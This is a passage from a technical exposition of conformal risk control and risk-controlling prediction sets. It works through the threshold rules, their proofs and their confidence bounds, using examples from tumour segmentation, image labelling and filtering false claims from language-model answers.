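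Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this loss on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand labels, using the WordNet hierarchy, which is 14 levels deep. They calibrated on 30,000 images and tested on 20,000, over 1,000 random splits. The target risk was 0.05, and the average risk was 0.0499, with a standard deviation of 0.0011 across splits.

The method met the target almost exactly, but dividing by 14 makes the target lenient. A risk of 0.05 is an average error of 0.7 steps, so the returned node could be one step off for 70 per cent of the images, whereas ordinary coverage at α = 0.05 would allow a wrong answer for only 5 per cent. A user of this loss should therefore decide how many steps of error are acceptable on average, then divide by 14 to get α.

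For short text answers, the same paper uses the F1 score, which measures how much the words of two texts overlap. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The loss is 1 minus the best F1 score between any returned candidate and any accepted answer.

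One example question in the paper is where Barack Obama was born, and the accepted answers are "Hawaii", "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Kapo'olani Medical Center". If the set contains only "Honolulu", its best match is "Honolulu, Hawaii", with precision 1 and recall 1/2, so F1 is 2/3 and the loss is 1/3.

The test used real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset and a system that finds Wikipedia passages and extracts candidate answers from them. With 2,500 calibration questions, 1,110 test questions and a target of 0.3, the average risk over 1,000 splits was 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.0150. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose 0.3 because answers with that loss were typically nearly correct. But an average loss of 0.3 could also come from perfect answers to 70 per cent of the questions and useless answers to the rest.

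This loss is monotone because it depends only on the best candidate, so adding wrong candidates doesn't increase it. The condition that the largest λ is safe still needs checking, because even the full list of candidates may lack a good answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues found several hundred candidates per question sufficient for the risks they wanted to control.

The smallest-set theorem doesn't cover these two losses, because the loss from leaving out one answer depends on which others are in the set. Leaving out "Honolulu, Hawaii" gives a smaller loss once the set contains "Honolulu". For such losses, Bates and colleagues give a greedy algorithm. It starts from an empty set, adds the answers whose probability times current loss exceeds a high cut-off, recomputes the losses of the remaining answers, lowers the cut-off slightly and repeats. The sets are nested because a larger λ continues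 the same run for longer.

### At least 90 per cent, or 90 per cent on average

"The set catches at least 90 per cent of the tumour" is a yes-or-no event, so ordinary conformal prediction can handle it. The score of a calibration image is the smallest λ at which the set contains 90 per cent of the true pixels, and we apply the rank rule from the first section to these scores. We can turn any monotone loss into a yes-or-no loss by setting it to 1 when the original loss exceeds a tolerance and to 0 otherwise. The new loss is also monotone. Mossina and Friedrich calibrated their polyp sets this way for 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of the pixels.

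Neither a bound on how often the event fails nor a bound on the average loss implies the other. Suppose the sets miss 11 per cent of the tumour in 90 images out of 100 and nothing in the other ten. The average miss is 9.9 per cent, which meets a target of 10, but only ten of the sets catch at least 90 per cent of the tumour. Now suppose the sets miss exactly 10 per cent in 90 images and the whole tumour in the other ten. Ninety of the 100 sets catch at least 90 per cent, but the average miss is 19 per cent.

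*Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol) uses both kinds of loss on the same data. The networks assign a label to every pixel, and the conformal method returns a set of labels for each pixel. A pixel counts as caught if its set contains the true label. The table gives the average number of labels per pixel, over ten runs, for ADE20K (everyday scenes, 150 labels) and LoveDA (aerial images, 7 labels).

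| Dataset | α | Average share of pixels missed is at most α | At least 75% of pixels caught, except in a share α of images | At least 90% of pixels caught, except in a share α of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 3.48 |
| LoveDA | 0.1 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.95 |
| LoveDA | 0.01 | 6.35 | 4.96 | 5.76 |

At α = 0.1, bounding the average miss gives much smaller sets than requiring 90 per cent of the pixels to be right. At α = 0.01 it gives larger ones, because an average miss of 1 per cent leaves almost no room for error in any image, while the yes-or-no condition lets every image miss a tenth of its pixels. The sets then average 6.35 of the seven labels per pixel, which makes them almost uninformative. When Mossina and colleagues required every pixel to be right, nearly every pixel received nearly every label.

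### Removing claims from generated text

A paragraph written by a language model also consists of many claims, some of which may be false. A set of alternative paragraphs would be unreadable, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead remove claims until the rest are true.

This is still a nested family. Each statement defines the set of all more specific statements that imply it. "Born in Kentucky" is implied by "born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and by every other birthplace in the state, and "born in the United States" is implied by many more. Removing a claim makes the text vaguer and the set larger. The text is correct exactly when the full truth belongs to its set, so a coverage guarantee for the set is a guarantee that the text is correct.

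The method uses a language model to split an answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question five more times, and the score is the number of new answers that repeat the claim. Suppose a biography has five claims with scores 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a human checker finds that those with scores 3 and 1 are false. The biography's score is 3, the highest score of any false claim. To remove both false claims, the method must keep only claims that score above 3, so it also loses the true claim with score 2.

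The threshold λ comes from the rank rule applied to the biographies' scores. For a new question, the method keeps the claims that score above λ, and with probability at least 1 − α they are all true. An answer with no claims left counts as true, just as a set containing the whole image misses nothing. The remaining claims are then merged into a text, and the guarantee assumes that merging neither adds nor drops a claim.

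Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three datasets, checking every claim by hand. For biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from 30 to 80 per cent while keeping about half of the claims. It raised the share from 78 to 93 per cent for Natural Questions and from 75 to 95 per cent for mathematics problems, keeping most of the claims in both.

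They also proved a version that requires only a given share of the kept claims to be true, but found that it gained little. Bounding the average share of false claims among those kept is harder, because removing a true claim raises that share. *IntroConformal* (2026) bounds this average for models that describe images, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) bounds it for medical questions.

Newer tests show how much text a strict target removes. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna, which decided after each Wikipedia search whether to search again. The table shows the results for 60 questions from Natural Questions, averaged over 100 random splits into 30 calibration and 30 test questions.

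| Target | Answers with at least one claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

At the 95 per cent target, about 98 per cent of the answers count as correct, but 83 per cent of them are empty. Among the answers that still contain a claim, 89 per cent are fully supported, which is below the target. The guarantee allows this because it covers all answers together, including empty ones.

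The small calibration set is part of the reason. With 30 examples, the rank for a 95 per cent target is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so λ is the largest of the 30 scores. One false claim that the system scored highly then sets the threshold for every answer, much as one badly scored pixel per image did for tumours. The other two datasets lost less, but at most 60 per cent of their answers had any claims left at that target, with both GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier experiment in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) used a fixed search procedure and kept between 4 and 31 per cent of the claims.

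In both experiments, the same model wrote the answers and judged whether the claims had support. The guarantee therefore applies to the model's own verdicts, and its value depends on how accurate they are.

The guarantee also fails if the answers change after calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in two ways in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and filtered answers from a smaller model, the share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most of all on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. Better scores would help, but a larger model doesn't necessarily produce them. In their biography tests, a small model trained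 to judge whether one text supports another did as well as large language models or better, with far less computation.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) points out that the filter can also be more reliable on some topics than on others, and that an imperfect score removes many accurate claims. It adapts the guarantee to the topic and trains the score so that the filter keeps more claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates separately for each group of questions.

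Removing claims also works badly when the claims depend on each other or when there is only one. In a chain of reasoning, deleting a false step can leave the next step without its premise, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as true. Deleting the only claim in an answer leaves nothing, so *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes the claim less specific instead, as when "born in 1809" becomes "born in the early nineteenth century". *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes the model more likely to generate reliable and useful answers, rather than editing the finished text.

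## Choosing the threshold so that the expected loss is bounded

Once a user has nested sets and a monotone loss with an upper bound B, only the threshold λ is left to choose. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that the natural choice, the smallest λ at which the average calibration loss is at most α, doesn't bound the risk. The average over a finite sample fluctuates, so this rule favours thresholds whose average loss is low by chance.

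In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for this by adding one imaginary example with the worst possible loss. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss of calibration example i at threshold λ. The rule takes the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no λ satisfies the condition, the rule takes the largest λ, which is safe for every example.

B stands in for the loss on the new example, which can't be computed because the example's true answer is unknown. Since that loss is at most B, the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α whenever the condition holds.

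Equivalently, the average calibration loss must be at most α − (B − α)/n, so the correction shrinks as n grows. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples, the average must be at most 0.0991 (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

Finding the threshold takes little computation. The sum of the losses never increases as λ increases, so a program can test the midpoint of the range, keep the half that contains the threshold, and repeat. Twenty steps narrow the range to about a millionth of its original length.

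### An example with nine images

With nine calibration images, α = 0.2 and B = 1, the sum of the losses plus 1 must be at most 2, so the losses must sum to at most 1. Suppose the sets miss the following shares of the nine images' tumour pixels at four thresholds. At λ = 1 the set is the whole image, so every loss is 0.

| Image | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
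| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Sum of missed shares | 2.45 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Images with any missed pixel | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

If the loss is the missed share, the sum first drops to 1 or below at λ = 0.7. If the loss is 1 for an image with any missed pixel and 0 otherwise, the sum is the number of images with a miss, and it first drops to 1 at λ = 0.98.

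The first threshold returns every pixel with a probability of at least 0.3, and the second returns every pixel with a probability of at least 0.02. At λ = 0.7, eight of the nine images still have missed pixels, but the fractions of tumour missed sum to less than 1. The rule would also accept eight perfect masks and one that misses its tumour completely, since those losses sum to 1.

With so few images, the correction is large. For a target of 0.2, the rule allows an average calibration loss of at most 0.111. The average at λ = 0.7 is 0.106, just under this limit.

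Aldirawi and Guo (2026) point out in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that B must bound the loss on new examples too, so the largest loss in the calibration set cannot replace it. The largest loss in the table is 0.60, and setting B = 0.6 would allow the nine losses to sum to as much as 1.4. The mask for a new image could still miss the whole tumour, a loss of 1, which would bring the ten losses to 2.4 and their average to 0.24.

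### Why the risk is at most α

Suppose for the proof that a user could also see the new image's true mask. Let λ* be the smallest threshold at which the ten losses, from the nine images and the new one, sum to at most 2, so that their average is at most 0.2. Such a threshold exists because every loss is 0 at λ = 1. A real user can't compute λ*, but the proof doesn't require them to.

1. **The expected loss of the new image at λ\* is at most 0.2.** The threshold λ* depends on the ten images as a group and would be the same whichever of them was the new one. Because the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the ten. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore the average of the ten losses there.
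2. **The rule's threshold is at least λ\*.** At the rule's threshold the nine calibration losses sum to at most 1, and the new image adds at most 1. The ten losses then sum to at most 2, and λ* is the smallest threshold at which they do. If the rule had to fall back on the largest λ, that is also at least λ*.
3. **The new image's loss is no larger at the rule's threshold than at λ\*.** This is monotonicity. The expected loss at the rule's threshold is therefore at most 0.2 as well.

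In general, there are n losses instead of nine, the limit is (n+1)α instead of 2, and the new image adds at most B. Right-continuity, the condition from the previous section, ensures that the sum of the n+1 losses is within the limit at λ* itself, not only at thresholds just above it.

In the table, λ* is 0.7 whatever the new image looks like, because the nine losses sum to more than 2 at λ = 0.5 and the ten losses can't sum to more than 1.95 at λ = 0.7. If the nine losses had summed to 1.05 at λ = 0.7, the rule would have given λ = 0.9, while λ* would have stayed at 0.7 for any new image with a loss of 0.95 or less at λ = 0.7. For those images, the rule's sets would have been larger than those at λ*, because the rule has to be applied without knowing the new image's loss.

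In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) separates the two ideas in this proof. Step 1 works for any loss, but Steps 2 and 3 need monotonicity to show that choosing the threshold without the new example can't raise the loss, a property he calls stability. Without monotonicity, the rule's risk can come arbitrarily close to B.

### A loss of 0 or 1 gives split conformal prediction

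When the loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, the loss of a calibration example is 1 exactly when its score is above λ. The condition becomes

(number of calibration scores above λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

which means that at least (n+1)(1−α) of the scores must be at or below λ. The smallest such λ is the score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the threshold of split conformal prediction. For the nine bird photographs, at most one score could lie above λ, so λ was 0.72, the second largest.

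Bates and colleagues had already extended the rank rule to any loss that is always 0 or 1, like those in the previous section. A graded loss may fall in many small steps as λ grows, so it has no single score and the rank argument no longer applies. The proof of conformal risk control uses the sum of the losses instead.

Graded losses also remove some noise. Calibrating on one randomly drawn true pixel per image, as in the experiment with handwritten digits, targets the same false negative rate through ordinary conformal prediction. At λ = 0.7 in the table, the expected number of drawn pixels that the sets miss is 0.95, the sum of the missed shares, but the actual number varies from draw to draw. In about a quarter of draws, the sets would miss two or more, and the threshold would have to be higher than 0.7. Almost as often, they would miss at most one even at λ = 0.5, and the threshold would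 be lower. The risk would still be at most 0.2 on average, but the size of the sets would depend on the draw.

### How far below the target the risk can fall

The risk should also stay close to α, or the sets are larger than they need to be. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, under some conditions,

risk ≥ α − 2B/(n+1).

The proof uses a threshold λ⁺, the smallest λ at which the sum of the losses of all n+1 examples, including the new one, plus B is at most (n+1)α. This condition is at least as strict as the rule's, so λ⁺ is at least as high as the rule's threshold, and the new example's loss at λ⁺ is no larger than its loss at the rule's threshold. By symmetry, the expected loss of the new example at λ⁺ is the average of all n+1 losses there.

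Just below λ⁺, those losses sum to more than (n+1)α − B. At λ⁺ only one example's loss can drop, by at most B, so the sum is still at least (n+1)α − 2B. Dividing by n+1 gives the bound α − 2B/(n+1).

The table shows what the rule allows and what the bound guarantees for α = 0.1 and B = 1.

| Calibration examples | Largest total loss allowed | Largest average loss allowed | Risk is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
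| 9 | 0 | 0 | no useful bound |
| 19 | 1 | 0.053 | no useful bound |
| 99 | 9 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 99.1 | 0.0991 | 0.0980 |
| 4,000 | 399.1 | 0.0998 | 0.0995 |

The lower bound needs more than exchangeability. The examples must be independent draws, the losses can't be negative, and for any fixed λ, the probability that an example's loss drops exactly there must be zero. Rounding the model's probabilities to two decimals would break this last condition, because the losses of many images would then drop at the same λ. Aldirawi and Guo handle such ties by replacing the second B with the largest total drop at any single threshold. If the tumours have thousands of pixels that enter the mask one at a time, that drop is tiny and the gap is close to B/(n+1). They also require that the smallest λ doesn't already meet the target. If the model is good enough that it does, the risk may be far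 below α, and nothing needs correcting.

For a loss of 0 or 1 the gap is at most 1/(n+1), as in the first section. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that graded losses need the factor 2, but their example doesn't show it. Take 99 calibration images, α = 0.0999, and a loss that falls from 1 to 0.9 early on and then to 0 at a random later threshold. The rule allows a total of 8.99, so nine images can still have a loss of 0.9 but ten can't. The new image then has a loss of 0.9 if it is among the ten slowest of the hundred. Its expected loss is 0.09, which is about 1/(n+1) below α, not 2/(n+1). (The published proof counts nine ranks where there are ten.)

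### The smallest usable calibration set

Even if every calibration loss is 0, the condition requires B/(n+1) ≤ α, so the rule needs

n ≥ B/α − 1.

For B = 1, this is the same minimum as for coverage, such as 9 examples at α = 0.1. The minimum depends only on the ratio of B to α. If the loss is a missed area of up to 50 square centimetres and the user will accept an average of 0.5, the minimum is 99, as it is for B = 1 and α = 0.01.

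With α = 0.1, the rule needs at least nine images. With exactly nine, it allows a total loss of 0, so the sets must catch every true pixel in all nine images, and using the missed-share loss gains nothing over requiring full coverage. With 19 images, the rule allows a total loss of 1, as in the worked example, and the missed-share loss starts to help.

Aldirawi and Guo prove that the minimum number of calibration images isn't a weakness of this particular rule. For example, when α = 0.2, three calibration images are one too few. Suppose some method returns a λ below the maximum whenever all three calibration losses are 0. Suppose also that there are four images, of which three have no loss at any λ and the fourth has its whole tumour missed until λ is just above the value that the method returns. If the images are shuffled and the last is used as the new image, the one with the missed tumour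 comes last with probability 1/4. The three calibration losses are then 0 and the loss on the new image is 1, so the risk is at least 0.25, which exceeds α.

The argument covers every deterministic method that uses only these calibration losses and must work for all exchangeable data. A method that also uses other data could do better. The limit applies separately to each group of patients that is calibrated on its own. For example, to control the risk at 0.1 for each of 20 tumour types, the user needs at least nine images of every type, and many more to get sets of a reasonable size.

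### Several targets, and data that change

A user may want to bound more than one loss, for example to keep the missed share of all lesion pixels to at most 0.1 and the missed share averaged over lesions to at most 0.2. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough to compute a threshold for each loss and use the largest. Every loss is monotone, so raising λ above the threshold for one loss cannot increase that loss. The least demanding targets then have risks below the user's limits.

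The rule can also allow for a known change in the inputs. Suppose half the calibration images came from an old camera and half from a new one, while 80 per cent of future images will come from the old one. Images from the old camera then get a weight w of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and images from the new camera get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For a new image with weight w, the rule takes the smallest λ for which

(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + wB) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α.

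The imaginary worst loss is given the new image's weight, so images of a kind that was rare in the calibration set get larger sets. The guarantee holds only if the weights are right and the relation between images and true masks hasn't changed. In a simulation with 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues made the test inputs more spread out than the calibration inputs. The ordinary rule missed the target, but the weighted rule met it, even with weights estimated by a model.

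If the change is unknown, a weaker result applies to independent examples. The risk is at most α plus B times the sum, over all calibration examples, of the total variation distance between that example's distribution and the new example's. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound adds up n distances, so it quickly becomes useless. With B = 1 and 100 calibration examples, a distance of only 0.001 each would raise a limit of 0.1 to 0.2.

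### Tests on polyps and photographs

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on the false negative rate in two settings, both with α = 0.1. For tumour masks, they pooled five public collections of polyp images and used PraNet's pixel scores. They calibrated on 1,000 images and measured the false negative rate on the other 781. For label sets, they used TResNet on MS COCO, with 4,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits.

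| Data | Calibration images | Test images | Mean risk | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 1,000 | 781 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| MS COCO | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |

Both mean risks lie between the lower bounds in the earlier table, 0.0980 and 0.0995, and the target of 0.1, so the rule uses almost all of the error that the user allows. This tests the theorem more than the networks, since a poor network would also have a mean risk near 0.1, but with larger sets.

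### What one calibration means for the user

A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same λ for every patient, so its risk can differ from the mean over the 1,000 splits. The standard deviation measures how much the risk varies between such hospitals. If the polyp results follow a bell curve, the measured risk was between about 0.076 and 0.121 in 95 per cent of splits, and above 0.1 in about 45 per cent. This is consistent with the guarantee, which bounds only the average risk over calibration sets.

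Some of the spread comes from the test images, because an average over 781 images is uncertain. Angelopoulos and Bates note the same effect when users check coverage on a finite test set. The calibration set and the test set contribute to the variance roughly in proportion to 1/1,000 and 1/781, so the part due to calibration has a standard deviation of about 0.0076 for polyps. The same reasoning gives about 0.0023 for MS COCO.

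A hospital that calibrates on 1,000 polyp images can expect its sets to miss, over the long run, an average of between 8.4 and 11.4 per cent of each polyp. It can't tell from the calibration data where in that range its own average falls. The standard deviation is slightly larger, at 0.0095, for ordinary coverage with the same n and α, because a loss that is always 0 or 1 varies more than a graded loss with the same mean. A hospital that must stay below 10 per cent with its own calibration set needs a stricter method, which the next section describes.

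A hospital whose long-run risk is exactly 0.1 doesn't have that risk on every kind of image. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, sorted polyp images by difficulty and found that, with one threshold for all of them, the share of missed pixels rose sharply on the hard ones. They instead estimate how each image's expected loss falls as λ grows, give all images the same estimated loss rather than the same λ, and choose that common loss with the conformal risk control rule. The overall guarantee holds even if the estimates are bad, because the sets are still ordered from less to more cautious. On the polyp images, this kept the missed share near the target at every level of difficulty. The estimates require labelled images that aren't used for calibration.

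## Guarantees for the calibration set in hand and for rare large losses

Write R(λ) for the risk at a fixed threshold and λ̂ for the threshold that a rule picks from the calibration data. Since the data are random, so are λ̂ and R(λ̂). Conformal risk control bounds only the average over calibration sets:

E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α.

Risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS), the method of Bates and colleagues, bound how often the calibration set leads to a bad threshold:

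P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

If many hospitals each calibrate on their own images with α = δ = 0.1, at least about nine in ten will have a long-run risk of at most 10 per cent. The rest will exceed 10 per cent without knowing it, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much. Statisticians have studied sets with this kind of guarantee for plain coverage since the 1940s, calling them tolerance regions.

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) compares the two guarantees for the false negative rate on MS COCO, over 10,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration photographs each. With conformal risk control, the risk exceeded the target in 43.76 per cent of splits. With RCPS it never did, but the sets contained 3.57 labels on average, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control.

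### A confidence bound at every threshold

RCPS uses the same nested sets and monotone losses as conformal risk control. It also assumes that the calibration examples are independent draws from the distribution of future examples, which is stronger than exchangeability. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each λ, compute the average calibration loss R̂(λ).
2. Add a margin to get an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ), a number that is at least R(λ) with probability 1 − δ or more.
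3. Take the smallest λ such that the bound is below α there and at every larger λ.

For the proof, let λ* be the smallest threshold whose true risk is at most α. Nobody knows λ*, but it is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the calibration data. If the risk falls continuously as λ grows, then R(λ*) is exactly α. (Bates and colleagues note that minor changes cover risks that jump.)

The risk is above α only at thresholds below λ*, so the method fails only if it picks one of those. By step 3, the bound at λ* is then also below α, and so below the true risk at λ*. A valid confidence bound falls below the true risk there with probability at most δ, so the method fails with probability at most δ.

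Because the risk is monotone, the bound needs to hold only at λ*. Suppose instead that the risk could rise and fall, and that 20 thresholds all had a risk just above α. If each bound had an independent 10 per cent chance of falling below α, at least one threshold would look safe with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. The bounds would then have to hold at all thresholds at once, or the user would need a method such as Learn then Test, which the next section describes.

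### The margin from Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest margin. It limits how far the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below their mean. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(R − R̂ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−snx) × E[e^(sn(R − R̂))].

Since the examples are independent, the expectation splits into n factors, one per example. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(−snx + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4x:

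P(R̂ ≤ R − x) ≤ e^(−2nx²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for x gives the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The rule is then to take the smallest λ for which

R̂(λ) < α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is 0.034, so the average calibration loss must stay below 0.1 − 0.034 = 0.066, compared with 0.099 for conformal risk control.

The Hoeffding margin shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much data only halves it. The correction in conformal risk control shrinks as 1/n, from 0.0009 with 1,000 examples to 0.0002 with 4,000. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 less than doubles the Hoeffding margin, from 0.034 to 0.059 with 1,000 examples.

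### Tighter bounds

The simple Hoeffding bound allows for a variance of 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss, but a loss between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1 has a variance of at most 0.09. Hoeffding also proved a sharper inequality that takes the mean into account. Bentkus's inequality compares the losses with n tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability R. The chance that the average loss is at most t is no more than 2.718 times the chance that the share of heads is at most t. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound uses either Hoeffding's sharper inequality or Bentkus's, whichever is stronger.

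If the loss is always 0 or 1, the sum of the losses follows a binomial distribution, and the factor of 2.718 is unnecessary. Bates and colleagues recommend this exact binomial bound for all such losses. The table compares the rules for n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1.

| Rule | Largest average calibration loss it allows |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (average guarantee) | 0.099 |
| RCPS, exact binomial (losses of 0 or 1 only) | 0.087 |
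| RCPS, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.082 |
| RCPS, sharper Hoeffding inequality alone | 0.080 |
| RCPS, simple Hoeffding | 0.066 |

None of these bounds takes into account how much the losses vary. If every image had a loss of 0.08, no margin would be necessary, but the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound would still add one. On the polyp images, the part of the spread due to calibration had a standard deviation of about 0.0076 with 1,000 images. A normal approximation turns this into a margin of about 0.010, which would allow an average loss of 0.090. But that approximation has no guarantee for finite samples, and in Bates and colleagues' simulations it often failed when the risk was small, unless n was large. The empirical Bernstein inequality has such a guarantee and uses the measured variance, but its constants are loose, so its margin for the same polyp losses would be about 0.026, larger than the Hoeffding–Bentkus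 margin.

The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound adapts to the variance through a betting game. To test whether the risk could be as high as 0.1, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each calibration image in turn that its loss will be below 0.1. If the gambler stakes a quarter of the capital each time, an image with no loss multiplies the capital by 1.025, and a completely missed tumour multiplies it by 0.775. If the risk is 0.1, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches 10 is at most 1/10. If it does reach 10, the gambler rejects a risk of 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. With this stake, 94 masks in a row with no loss would be enough. The upper bound is the smallest risk that the gambler can reject.

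The gambler sets each stake using only the losses seen so far and bets more when those losses have varied little, so low-variance losses give a tighter bound.

Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses with means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, using between 100 and 10,000 examples and a million repetitions of each setting. The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound was the tightest for every graded loss they tried. For losses of 0 or 1, it did about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus, although Hoeffding–Bentkus was tighter more often, especially for small means or small δ. They recommend Waudby-Smith–Ramdas for all bounded losses except those that can only be 0 or 1.

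A bound that Gaffke proposed in 2005 now seems to do better than betting methods, which Voráček and Orabona's *STaR-Bets* still described as the state of the art in 2025. To compute Gaffke's bound, we add one imaginary loss of 1 to the n calibration losses, as conformal risk control does when B = 1. We then average the n+1 values with random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of nonnegative weights that sum to one. The bound is the value that this random average, L⁺, stays below with probability 1 − δ. We can estimate it by drawing many sets of weights.

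Gaffke conjectured that the bound was valid, and Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved it for independent data in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, found that Gaffke's interval was the shortest in all their simulations. With losses of 0 or 1 it equals the exact binomial interval, and for large n its width matches that of the normal approximation. Ming and colleagues also construct slightly better bounds but expect little practical gain from them. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) shows that no other bound that ranks samples in the same order can beat Gaffke's.

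The RCPS proof needs only a valid bound at one threshold, so Gaffke's bound can replace the others directly. Each random weight averages 1/(n+1), so conformal risk control keeps the mean of L⁺ at or below α, while RCPS with Gaffke's bound requires L⁺ itself to be at most α with probability 1 − δ.

### How many calibration examples to collect

Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10 per cent of the true risk. By this rule, their simulations suggest about 1,000 examples for a target of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001.

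These numbers are too low for losses of 0 or 1, which vary more than graded losses with the same mean. Under the normal approximation with δ = 0.1, reducing the margin to 10 per cent of the risk requires about 1,500 examples for a target risk of 0.1, 16,000 for 0.01 and 164,000 for 0.001. With fewer examples, the guarantee still holds but the sets are larger.

The smallest usable calibration set is also larger than for conformal risk control. Suppose a loss of 0 or 1 has a true risk just above α. Then n calibration examples show no loss at all with a probability of about (1 − α)^n. If that probability is above δ, even a perfect calibration result isn't strong enough evidence, so the user needs

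n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.1 this gives 22 examples, compared with nine for conformal risk control. The simple Hoeffding bound needs 116. In the earlier example with nine tumour images and α = 0.2, conformal risk control chose λ = 0.7. A guarantee with 90 per cent confidence would need at least 11 images. With only nine, the hospital would have to return the whole image.

If the loss has no upper limit, no valid method can give a finite bound without further assumptions. Bates and colleagues therefore offer a bound for losses whose standard deviation is at most a known multiple of their mean. In practice, the user has to guess or estimate that multiple.

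### An average guarantee or one for this calibration set

Snell and Griffiths object that users need a guarantee for their own calibration set, not an average over possible ones. They cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut wants to know about this vehicle, so the average life of "an imaginary population of space vehicles" like it would be little comfort. Similarly, a hospital has one calibration set and one threshold, and wants to know how that threshold will perform.

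Their own method picks the smallest λ for which L⁺ is at most α with probability 0.95. On MS COCO, the risk exceeded the target in 5.11 per cent of splits, close to the 5 per cent this setting allows. The method returned 3.04 labels per set, only 4 per cent more than conformal risk control. RCPS returned 22 per cent more than conformal risk control because it used a Hoeffding bound in this comparison. Most of its extra labels therefore came from the loose bound rather than the high-probability guarantee.

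With small samples, the method can be much more cautious than it needs to be. In a simulation with ten calibration examples and a target risk of 0.4, the risk exceeded the target for 0.11 per cent of calibration sets, although the method allows 5 per cent. Under conformal risk control, it exceeded the target for 20.92 per cent. The average risk was 0.18 under the method and 0.34 under conformal risk control.

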